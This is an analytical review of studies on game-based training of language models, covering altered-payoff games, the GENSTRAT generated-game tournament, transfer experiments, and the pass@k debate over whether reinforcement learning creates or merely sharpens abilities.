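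The models in the top row were already cooperating in every round of the original game. If they had ignored the new payoffs and kept cooperating, they would have scored exactly 96. Georgousis and colleagues nonetheless see the 96-point scores as a sign that these models responded to the change.

Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking provides better evidence, even though its score is lower. It averaged 32 points in the original game, which is what two constant defectors would get, and 68 with the new payoffs, so it must have cooperated much more. The result is uncertain because scores varied across the five matches with a standard deviation of 32.6. Defecting is still right if you expect the other player to defect, so scoring below 96 isn't necessarily a mistake.

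In the altered rock-paper-scissors, paper against rock was worth 3 points instead of 1. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then on average rock earns *s* − 3*p*, paper earns 3*r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. In equilibrium all three averages must be 0, which gives 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors.

The move to favour is scissors, which beats paper. Paper's larger prize makes this easy to miss, and Georgousis and colleagues themselves describe good play as favouring the actions with higher rewards. A player who kept choosing uniformly would lose an average of two-thirds of a point per round to someone who always played paper, or 16 points over the 24-round match.

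Many of the models stayed close to uniform play and scored near zero. When a model plays a copy of itself, this mistake is visible in how often it chooses each move but not in total points, because two uniform players average zero whatever the prize. Reversing which move beats which had less effect on the stronger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, but made Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 less consistent.

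Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game to test more cleanly whether a model follows remembered play or the payoffs. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered game, the player who refuses gets 40 points. The two strategies now differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40, which a player following the human habit would accept and a player who wants the most points should refuse.

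When the models made their own offers, most never faced one in that range, so Bin Tareaf gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Of the twelve models, only a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 put its cut-off in the right place. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as the human habit would suggest. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. The DeepSeek model was the only one with reasoning training, so it is too early to credit that training for the difference.

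A model can also move closer to the right answers on average without reading the payoffs more carefully. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, used more than 2,400 two-player, two-action games. It trained four models to predict how often people chose each action, then asked the models to choose for themselves. Their choices moved closer to both human play and equilibrium, which looks like a strategic skill learned from the prediction task.

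But the models had mostly become less confident by the same amount in every game. If a model puts 95% on one action in games where the equilibrium probability is closer to 60%, lowering its confidence everywhere will improve its average score but make it worse in games where one action is always best. Reporting results for those games separately would show whether training taught the model to distinguish them from games that call for a mixed strategy.

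## Does the gain carry over to different games?

A model that adjusts to new payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma may still do badly at a game with different rules. Researchers call improvement on games or tasks outside the training set "transfer." The conclusions they can draw from transfer depend on how different the new task is from the training tasks.

Near transfer is improvement at a new game that needs the same skill as the training game. For example, a model trained on tic-tac-toe might get better at Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four. This would suggest that the model learned something general about building and blocking lines, but not that it got better at an unrelated skill such as bluffing.

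Far transfer is improvement at a different kind of game, such as poker after training on tic-tac-toe. These games share little beyond rules, an opponent and a need to plan, so an improvement could reflect a general strategic skill. But the model could also just be following rules and giving valid answers more reliably. That probably explains the jump at Pig Dice after training on tic-tac-toe.

The new task may also be something other than a game, such as maths. Better maths scores, like those in SPIRAL, are weak evidence of strategic capability, but they are useful for comparison. If game training improves both maths and play in new games, better general reasoning may explain both gains. If a model trained only on maths improves just as much at the new games, the game training wasn't necessary for the gain.

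### Making new games from a seed

The best test games are ones not described in any model's training data. The GENSTRAT system, by Shadarevian and colleagues, generates such games on demand. Each is a two-player, zero-sum card game with hidden cards, and most involve betting. Kuhn Poker and the slightly larger Leduc Hold'em, which has two rounds of betting, belong to the same family.

The program makes random choices fixed by a whole number called a seed, so the same seed and settings always produce the same game. It first decides what phases the game has and how they connect. It then chooses the deck, the size of the hands, the order of betting, any auctions or chances to look at an opponent's card, and how hands score. Each component comes with its own rule text, so the program can also put together a rulebook.

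Many random combinations make poor games, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if, for example, players need more than ten moves each on average or one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these that were as different from one another as possible.

In the game from seed 4643, for example, the deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips, and pays 3 chips into the pot. After the first round of betting, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw another card. A player's final score is the sum of their cards' ranks, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3. Habits from ordinary poker, such as treating a king as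 a strong card, could mislead a player here.

A model can't have memorised the solution to a game invented after it was trained, but it can still apply what it learned about betting and bluffing in general. Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure this transfer.

### Five measures of complexity

GENSTRAT describes each game with five measures. Shadarevian and colleagues calculate them by simulating play between simple programs, so the measures don't depend on how well language models play.

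| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on the rest of the deal |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is |
| Information | How much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when planning |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action near the best one |

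Temporal contingency mattered most. It is the share of the variance in payoffs that arises because one action's advantage over another depends on how the game continues. Suppose a deal can continue in two equally likely ways. Betting earns 3 chips in the first and loses 1 in the second, while checking earns 0 in both. The variance of these four payoffs is 2.25, of which 0.25 arises because betting is better on average, 1 because the first continuation is better on average, and 1 because betting's advantage depends on the continuation. Temporal contingency is therefore 1 / 2.25, or 44%. It would be 0 if betting always earned exactly 1 chip more than checking.

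### The tournament

Nine models played one another in April and May 2026. Three newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, joined in September but met only three to five opponents each. The tournament had 40,412 matches, each a single deal. To reduce the effect of luck, the models played each random seed twice, swapping seats for the second match.

On each turn, a model chose from a menu of legal actions. If the game program couldn't read the model's answer, it played a random legal action, but this happened on at most 0.33% of moves. Format errors therefore explain very little of the results, unlike in SPIRAL.

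The ratings use chips instead of wins. If model *i* plays model *j*, the margin *y* is the chips that *i* gains minus the chips that *j* gains, so winning 3 chips gives a margin of 6. Shadarevian and colleagues fit

*y* = α<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> + error

and set the ratings α to add up to zero. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B last with −2.56, so the predicted margin between them is 3.28 chips per game. The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals of the first four models overlap.

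Like Elo, this method gives each model a single number, which would work badly if the models beat one another in cycles. There is little sign of that. Of the 47 pairs that met, 41 had an average margin in the direction that the ratings predict, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Ratings based on wins alone put the models in a somewhat different order, with a rank correlation of 0.77. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

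Harder games separated the models more. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest, which is 1.7 times as large. Part of this increase comes from higher stakes, and adjusting for them reduces the ratio to 1.35. Shadarevian and colleagues also used the models' results to decide which games counted as hard, but choosing games by temporal contingency alone gave a similar gap of 5.2 chips. A training study that used only the easiest games could therefore miss a real improvement.

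### Play against an exact equilibrium

Ratings show only how models compare with one another. To measure how far the models are from perfect play, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated exact equilibria for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy, taking both seats.

The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. A separate check of individual decisions measured the share of moves that lost nothing against the equilibrium. For the strong models, this share fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third. For the weak models, it fell from 89% to 69%. The figures for the hardest third are less reliable because only two of its 16 games were small enough to check.

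A player can break even against an equilibrium and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always picking paper breaks even against uniform play. The strongest models had a similar weakness, since they nearly always gave the same answer where an equilibrium player would vary its moves. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could exploit this for only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. But the estimate assumes that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else, so it could miss losses that build up over several decisions.

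### Predicting results on new games

If the ratings measure a general skill, they should predict results in games that weren't used to set them. Shadarevian and colleagues made predictions for ten new games before any model had played them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96. For ten generated games without betting, it was 0.83.

They also used the system to build six games of other kinds (three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation), which ten models played. The rank correlation with the original ratings was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for all six together. With ten models, swapping four separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of 0.95.

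A model that is better at everything would also produce this pattern. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this explanation with LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. They calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models with the same LMArena score:

(*r<sub>xy</sub>* − *r<sub>xz</sub>r<sub>yz</sub>*) / √((1 − *r<sub>xz</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>yz</sub>*²))

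Here *x* is the original rating, *y* is the result on the new games, *z* is the LMArena score, and each *r* is the correlation between two of them. Suppose *r<sub>xy</sub>* is 0.95. If *x* and *y* each had a correlation of 0.8 with *z*, the partial correlation between *x* and *y*, controlling for *z*, would be 0.86. If they each had a correlation of 0.95 with *z*, the partial correlation would be only 0.49.

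The partial correlation was 0.90, which suggests that the games measure something LMArena doesn't. However, with only ten models, the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also an imperfect control, since voters may reward a pleasant style as well as good reasoning. Controlling for scores on a hard reasoning test could leave a weaker link between the two sets of games.

### Using GENSTRAT to test training

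GENSTRAT finds that models that are good at some games tend to be good at others. But it compares released models and does not test any model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether training on one game improves play at another.

The same method could test training directly. After training ends and the developers have chosen which version to report, they would draw new seeds. The base model and the fine-tuned model would play the same deals with the same seats, opponents and menus. The difference in their margins on each game would measure the effect of training. Because the claim is about games in general, the interval around the average difference should reflect variation between games as well as luck within them.

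Giving a third model the same amount of training on maths would help control for general capability. If game training raised the margin by 0.5 chips per game and maths training raised it by 0.4, most of the improvement would not depend on practising games.

Shadarevian and colleagues ran one experiment with nearly this design, though it varied how long models could think rather than how they were trained. Low-effort and high-effort versions of four models played the same deals against the same opponents. The high-effort version won 0.06 to 0.53 more chips per game in all four cases, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. The experiment produced 260 pairs of results across the four models, so a training study looking for small gains would need many more.

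A model that has trained on a generator's games may have learned how those games usually work without becoming a better strategist elsewhere, so testing it on new seeds isn't enough. Developers could leave a component such as auctions out of training and use it only in the test, or they could test on the market and the negotiation. For small models, they could also lower the generator's complexity setting, because a model that can't follow several pages of rules will fail regardless of its strategic ability.

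### From small games to larger relatives

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a before-and-after experiment with established games. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already follow instructions and reason step by step, through self-play on small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi. They then tested it on a larger, related game for each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and Simple Hanabi, respectively. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help the team play cards in the right order.

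In each test, a model played 1,000 games against a search program in Connect Four, against a near-equilibrium strategy in Leduc Hold'em, or with a copy of itself in Hanabi. Scores run from 0, for the worst result any model got, to 100, for the best possible result. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 points at Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 at Simple Hanabi.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with strategy. In a second experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 33.1 to 44.5 at Kuhn Poker, which the model had practised, and from 7.3 to 53.9 at Leduc Hold'em, which it had not. The gain was four times as large on the unfamiliar game, which suggests that the base model was failing at something basic, such as giving a valid answer within the allowed length. Training penalised such failures directly. An invalid move ended the game and lost the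 model 10 points, while good play could earn at most 4, and long answers reduced the reward.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a specialist on each small game. The specialists are good controls for one another, because all of them practised giving short, valid answers. These are their scores on the larger games, averaged over both seats where the seats differ:

| Trained on | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
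|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn Poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| All three | 20.0 | 54.6 | 36.8 |

Each specialist did better than the other two at the game related to the one it was trained on, as near transfer would predict. The poker specialist led by about 17 points at Leduc Hold'em, which is good evidence that it learned something about poker. The leads in the other two games were only 2.6 and 4.1 points. The reported improvement implies that the base model scored about 14 at Simple Hanabi, so the specialist trained only on tic-tac-toe gained about four-fifths as much there as the Hanabi specialist did, which learning to cooperate can't explain.

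Some results are also hard to explain. A model trained on both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker scored only 11.5 at Simple Hanabi, while models trained on either game alone scored more than 29. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of cooperative training, but the single-game models had none either. The two games may have interfered with each other, or results may differ a lot from one training run to the next.

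A model's score on a training game was also a poor predictor of its score on a new game. Yuan and colleagues used the learning method from SPIRAL to train another model on all three games. It scored slightly higher than their own model at Kuhn Poker, one of the training games (42.1 against 40.1), but only 6.1 at Leduc Hold'em, which it had not trained on.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on maths, science and general knowledge questions. The model trained on all three games gained an average of 2.1 points when it worked alone, 3.5 when copies of it debated the answer, and 3.0 when copies worked together. Yuan and colleagues see the larger gains with several copies as evidence of skill in working with other agents. But the extra gain is small, and one of the seven tests had only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by almost half a point. They also argue that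 cooperative games prepare a model for cooperative work, yet the specialist in Hanabi, a cooperative game, averaged 81.5% when copies worked together, the same as the poker specialist. A general improvement in reasoning or following instructions fits these results at least as well.

### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

*Stratagem* tries to encourage transfer by changing the reward. It trains Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games as SPIRAL, but GPT-4 also grades the model's written reasoning. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general methods, such as listing the cases and calculating an expected value. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning develops over the course of the game. If *A* is the usual learning signal from the game's result, the new signal is

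*A* × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win that relies entirely on knowledge of one game has a φ of 0, so the model gets no credit for winning.

The test used three games outside the training set, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the opponent. The model had a higher win rate than one trained by SPIRAL's method at Snake (35% vs. 15%), Pig Dice (96% vs. 76%), and Truth and Deception (80% vs. 72%), in which one player tries to mislead the other. These figures are weak evidence because there were only ten matches per game, so a 20-point difference means two more wins. Ten matches also can't produce a score of 76% or 96%, even if draws count as half, so it is unclear how the scores were calculated. The comparison leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped.

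On tests outside games, the trained model scored higher than the base model. It scored 20%, up from 10%, on one 30-question maths competition, a difference of three correct answers, and 77.9% on a programming test, up about 10 points. The improvement is most likely in general reasoning, because training directly rewards it, and might not depend on the games. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning on maths problems in the same way and checking whether the scores rise as much.

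### Comparing game training with maths training

*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from two instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained copies on maths alone or on one of three games. The games were choosing an action from a payoff table, tic-tac-toe, and Who's the Spy, in which three players share a secret word and a fourth has a similar one. Players describe their words and then vote on who has the different word.

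The table shows how often each version of the larger model succeeded in 100 rounds. For payoff tables, success means choosing an equilibrium action. In the other two games, it means beating Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Payoff tables | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Maths | 39% | 31% | 18% |
| Payoff tables | 64% | 23% | 27% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 57% | 78% | 33% |
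| Who's the Spy | 43% | 38% | 37% |

Training on tic-tac-toe raised the score on payoff tables by 17 points, while maths training left it unchanged. Training on payoff tables, however, lowered the score at tic-tac-toe by 17 points. The gain on payoff tables could be real strategic transfer, since both games require thinking about what the other player will do. But a skill in anticipating opponents should have helped in both games, so the model may have learned something narrower.

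During training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied some payoff tables by −1, which they say preserves the equilibria. That is true only if the model treats lower numbers as better in those tables. Otherwise the change reverses every preference, and cooperating becomes the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The smaller model's results show why the maths control is useful. Before training, it succeeded on only 7% of payoff tables. Random choice would be right half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games used, so many of its answers were probably invalid. Tic-tac-toe training raised its score to 32%, but maths training raised it to 21%, so much of the gain may not depend on training with a game.

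Lyu and colleagues also trained models on maths and all three games, one after another. They report that the larger model then averaged 57.4% on four general tests, compared with 42.0% after maths alone. But the four scores listed for the maths model average 52.5%, so the real difference is 4.9 points, not 15.4. Most of it comes from two tests of knowledge and reasoning on which maths training had made the model worse. The combined model also won only 36% of its tic-tac-toe games, slightly fewer than the base model. Since its general scores rose without better play in that game, they can't be taken as a sign of better strategy.

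A final experiment with the smaller model varied the training opponent. The model won 46% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.5 Flash after training against Gemini, and 75% after training only against Qwen3-14B. Its average on the general tests differed much less, at 29.6% after training against Gemini and 35.0% after training against Qwen3-14B. For Who's the Spy, the choice of opponent made little difference to either score. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training opponent mainly affects the game being trained, but the 5.4-point difference on the general tests is as large as many of the gains that these studies report. Testing a model against a new opponent therefore can't replace testing it on a new game, because a model may pass one test and fail the other.

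## Did training create the ability or bring out one already there?

Even if a fine-tuned model beats new opponents at new games, training may only have brought out an ability that the base model already had but rarely used.

If game training only brings out what the base model can already do, the base model's abilities limit what more of the same training can achieve. Anyone who has the base model might also be able to bring out the same ability with little effort, for instance with a better prompt.

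A single-attempt score can't show whether training created an ability or brought out one already there. Suppose a model's average score on a set of problems rises from 30% to 60%. It may have gone from solving each problem 30% of the time to solving each one 60% of the time. Or it may have always solved 30% of the problems, and now also always solves another 30% that it never solved before.

### Counting successes over many attempts

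Researchers try to separate these cases by giving both models many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A base model might solve a puzzle 2% of the time before training and 60% of the time after. With one attempt, the gap is 58 percentage points. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 73% chance of at least one success, and with 256 attempts it has a 99% chance, so the gap almost disappears. If the base model's success rate were 0, more attempts would never close the gap.

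In practice *p* is unknown. Researchers therefore draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With 10 attempts, 1 success and *k* = 5, it is 126/252, so pass@5 is 0.5. That makes sense, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the one that succeeded. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 0.41, and that shortcut is too low on average.

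When *k* equals *n*, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did, so one lucky answer can decide whether a problem counts as solved. A score of 0 doesn't prove the model can't solve the problem. Using the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.6% after 64 failures, or 1.2% after 256. A language model also gives nearly every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce almost any answer. Saying that the base model can't solve a problem therefore always means that it didn't solve it within some number of attempts.

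Pass@k can also rise without any new ability, because when *k* is large, making rare solutions slightly more likely can noticeably raise the score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a case in which training makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely. For a problem with a success rate of 0.2%, the rate rises only to 0.24%, but pass@512 rises from 64% to 71%.

### The case that training only sharpens

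Yue and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reinforcement learning often raised single-attempt scores, but base models given many attempts caught up and sometimes solved more problems. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that the model concentrates on answers it could already produce.

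In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. The learning signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the signal is zero. With eight attempts per group, a problem the model solves 1% of the time is solved at least once in only about 8% of groups. The model therefore learns least from the problems that would require a new ability.

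Several later experiments fit this account. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts per problem solved 98% of 100 test problems, and versions trained with GRPO solved 95.7% to 96.7%. The base model could already solve nearly every problem, but that left only two on which training could have shown a new ability.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-14B on 30 maths problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, so it isn't evidence that training narrowed the model's abilities. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model never solved, which is more informative. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result but warned that other training recipes might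 do better.

The pattern also appears outside maths. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models to assign hospital stays to billing categories. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher on pass@1 than one trained only by imitation, but lower on pass@8. The most common answer among its eight attempts was right more often, so the model had become better at settling on answers it already gave.

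*Echo Chamber* (2025) traces the effect to pretraining. It studied small models pretrained on known mixtures of data, and found that reinforcement learning generally made them settle on the answer format of one part of the mixture. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify what pretraining supplied, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do nothing else.

How much variety a model loses depends on the training method. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compared two methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with PPO got all 32 attempts right more often than those trained with GRPO, but they also got none right more often. The PPO results came from one training seed.

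### Evidence that training can go further

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, trained the model GLM 4.5 Air to search document collections and answer questions. One version learned to write reports on biomedical questions. Its best score among *k* attempts rose at every *k* tested, and after three rounds of training, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. If training had only sharpened abilities the base model already had, we would expect the two models' scores to converge as *k* grows.

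Sixteen failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. A second KARL model correctly answered, at least once, 37.2% of the training questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The base model might have done about as well by luck if it had tried again. If its true success rate on each of those questions were 3%, another 16 attempts would have solved about 39% of them at least once. Giving the base model a second set of attempts would have been a simple control.

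The curriculum study used 256 attempts per problem and changed the training to get around GRPO's missing signal. It first identified problems that the model could barely solve or not solve at all. In each round, a teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student imitated the solutions before reinforcement learning began. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models and three maths tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

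The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, and they failed on only 38 cases that the base models had solved. Chance can't plausibly explain such a lopsided result. However, the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create a new ability by itself.

The base models' scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved only 15.2% of one set of maths problems on its first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. If the test cut off long answers or failed to parse them, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer. The counts of unsolved problems are also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53, but the reported count is 86.

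Another approach is to change what training rewards. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of *p*, the single-attempt success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves towards maximising the average of log *p* instead, which weights each problem by 1/*p*. A problem the model solves 1% of the time then counts 50 times as much as one it solves half the time. The paper reports that its models needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO models to reach the same score on maths problems. Sharpening may therefore result partly from the usual training objective rather than from a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

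### Varying attempts and rounds of interaction

Most of this evidence comes from problems that the model answers in one go, whereas in a game the model acts, sees what happens and acts again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that also works this way, in which the model can search for information before it answers. The paper's measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to *T* rounds of interaction (here, searches).

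The second number matters because some questions seem to need several steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model must look up the director and then search for that person. Zhai and colleagues call these bridge questions. They also tested comparison questions, which need two separate searches, and maths problems with no search tool. Each set had 100 problems.

All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned through GRPO on 200 search questions, with a reward only for correct answers. Another learned to imitate model solutions to the same 200 questions. These are the success rates on bridge questions with up to five searches:

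| Attempts | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning starts slightly behind the base model and ends 4 points ahead, the opposite of what sharpening would produce. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training added new abilities but made the model slightly less reliable.

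With 64 attempts, the base model solved 3 bridge questions without searching, 67 with one search and 76 with two. So most of these questions didn't need two searches after all, perhaps because the model already knew one of the facts or could guess it. More than two searches made little difference to either the base model or the one trained with reinforcement learning, so training didn't teach the model to carry out longer chains of searches.

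### Five problems gained and one lost

The 4-point lead comes from only six problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved five bridge questions that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, and it failed one that the base model solved. The other 94 provide no evidence about which model is better on this measure, because the models either both solved or both failed each one.

An exact test gives the probability, *p*, of a split at least as uneven as 5–1 if training made no difference. In that case, each of the six problems would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. Six tosses can fall in 64 ways, and 7 of them give the trained model at least five. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction gives 14/64, so *p* is about 0.22. With only six such problems, even the usual 0.05 threshold would require a 6–0 split.

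The same test can be applied to the paper's other counts:

| Comparison | Solved only by the first model | Solved only by the second | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning vs. base, bridge | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning vs. base, comparison | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning vs. base, maths | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Imitation vs. base, bridge | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning vs. imitation, bridge | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

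Training left maths scores unchanged overall, yet six problems switched between solved and unsolved, which illustrates how much results on individual problems can change by chance.

Combining the two search tasks gives 10 problems gained and 2 lost, with a *p* of about 0.04. That is the best statistical case for expansion, but Zhai and colleagues interpret the two tasks differently, claiming substantial expansion only on bridge questions. Many of the comparison questions can be answered by guessing between two options, yet without searching, the base model got only 6 of 100 right in 64 attempts. It must often have failed to commit to an answer, so training may have helped mainly by getting it to commit to one.

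The paper's other evidence is mostly weak. The model trained with reinforcement learning also solved more bridge questions than the base model with one, two and three searches, by 4, 4 and 2 problems. Each test used new attempts, which makes luck in sampling a less likely explanation, but all of them used the same questions and the same trained model. A version saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base model. A separate run that added a reward for exploration and stopped early gained four problems and lost three.

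Zhai and colleagues also simulated repeating the test, by redrawing 64 attempts per problem at each model's observed success rate. They say this rules out sampling noise. However, if the base model failed a problem in all 64 attempts, its observed rate is 0, so the simulation assumes it can never solve that problem, which is the point in doubt. Even so, the average net gain on bridge questions shrank from 4 problems to 2.3. The interval for problems gained excludes zero for bridge questions, but it also does for maths, where training had no overall effect.

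Their explanation of the gain also conflicts with calling it a new ability. They found that training shifted probability towards strategies the base model already used, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". They define expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. If the base model already has the right strategy but rarely uses it, it should eventually succeed with more attempts.

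The 9-to-1 result against imitation is stronger, although it was the most striking of several comparisons and each method had only one full training run. It suggests that the model could reach more answers after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The imitation model tried an average of 14.7 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40.1 for the base model and 45.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the 9-to-1 gap therefore probably comes from imitation narrowing the range of searches the model tries, so the gap can't show that reinforcement learning added anything to the base model.

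### Why pass@k doesn't carry over to games

A model's pass@k on a game depends on how strong its opponent is, whereas a maths problem is the same on every attempt. In the SPIRAL experiments, random play won 24.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would give it a 99% chance of winning at least one game in 16 (pass@16). Against a perfect opponent, even an expert would have a pass@k of zero, however many games it played. Pass@k could therefore greatly overstate a random player's ability or greatly understate an expert's.

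A player also can't keep only the best of many matches. Someone with 64 answers to a maths problem can check them and submit a correct one, but a negotiator who wins one deal out of 64 can't discard the 63 losses. In card games, a single win may show only that the player was dealt good cards.

Pass@k can also overstate ability when applied to single moves, because there are often few legal moves. If a position has five legal moves and only one is good, a player choosing at random has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in 16 tries. In poker, good play requires the right mixture of actions. A player who should bluff a third of the time but does so 2% of the time will eventually bluff, and pass@k would count that as success.

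### Elicitation tests for games

A better test is to give the base and fine-tuned models the same fixed positions, sample perhaps 64 moves from each, and use a solver to measure how often each model picks a move that loses nothing. Researchers would then compare these rates with the rate for random legal play. Suppose random play picks such a move 20% of the time, the base model 45% and the fine-tuned model 95%. Then the base model already had some ability to find these moves, and training made it much more reliable. If the base model had also scored 20%, it would be more likely that training created the ability.

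Looking only at complete games would make the base model's partial ability look almost like no ability. If a game requires four correct moves in a row, the base model gets through it 4% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%.

Researchers can also test the base model with voting, which means sampling its move many times from the same position and playing the most common one. Unlike keeping the best of many matches, voting can be used in a real game because it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. If the base model with voting plays as well as the fine-tuned model does without it, training has mostly saved computing time. Voting doesn't suit games that require mixed strategies, because it turns a mixture into a single move. Exploitability is a better measure for those games.

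The base model should also get as much time to reason as the fine-tuned model uses. In games, reasoning time is the closest counterpart to the number of searches in PASS@(k,T). GPT-4 went from worst to best at *Sea Battle* when prompted to think step by step, which shows that short answers can greatly understate a model's ability.

Other tests change the base model's prompt by clarifying the rules or adding a few solved positions. A rule hint should explain which moves are legal and how scoring works without giving away the strategy. Solved examples can hurt performance, as they did on Nie and colleagues' payoff tables, so researchers should try several prompts and choose among them using positions that are not in the final test.

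If prompting fails, light training on the answer format alone can be used to test for an existing ability, as well as being a control. A large improvement would suggest that the model could already play but couldn't give its moves in the required format. The test depends on examples that contain no good play, since even the few dozen solutions per round in the curriculum study may have taught new ways of reasoning.

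These tests are better at finding an existing ability than at proving that none existed. If one of them brings the base model up to the fine-tuned model's level, training wasn't necessary to create that ability. If they all fail, a better prompt might still have worked, so researchers who claim that training created the ability should report which prompts they tried and how many moves they sampled. They should also give the fine-tuned model the same help, because hints that improve both models equally don't explain the gap between them.

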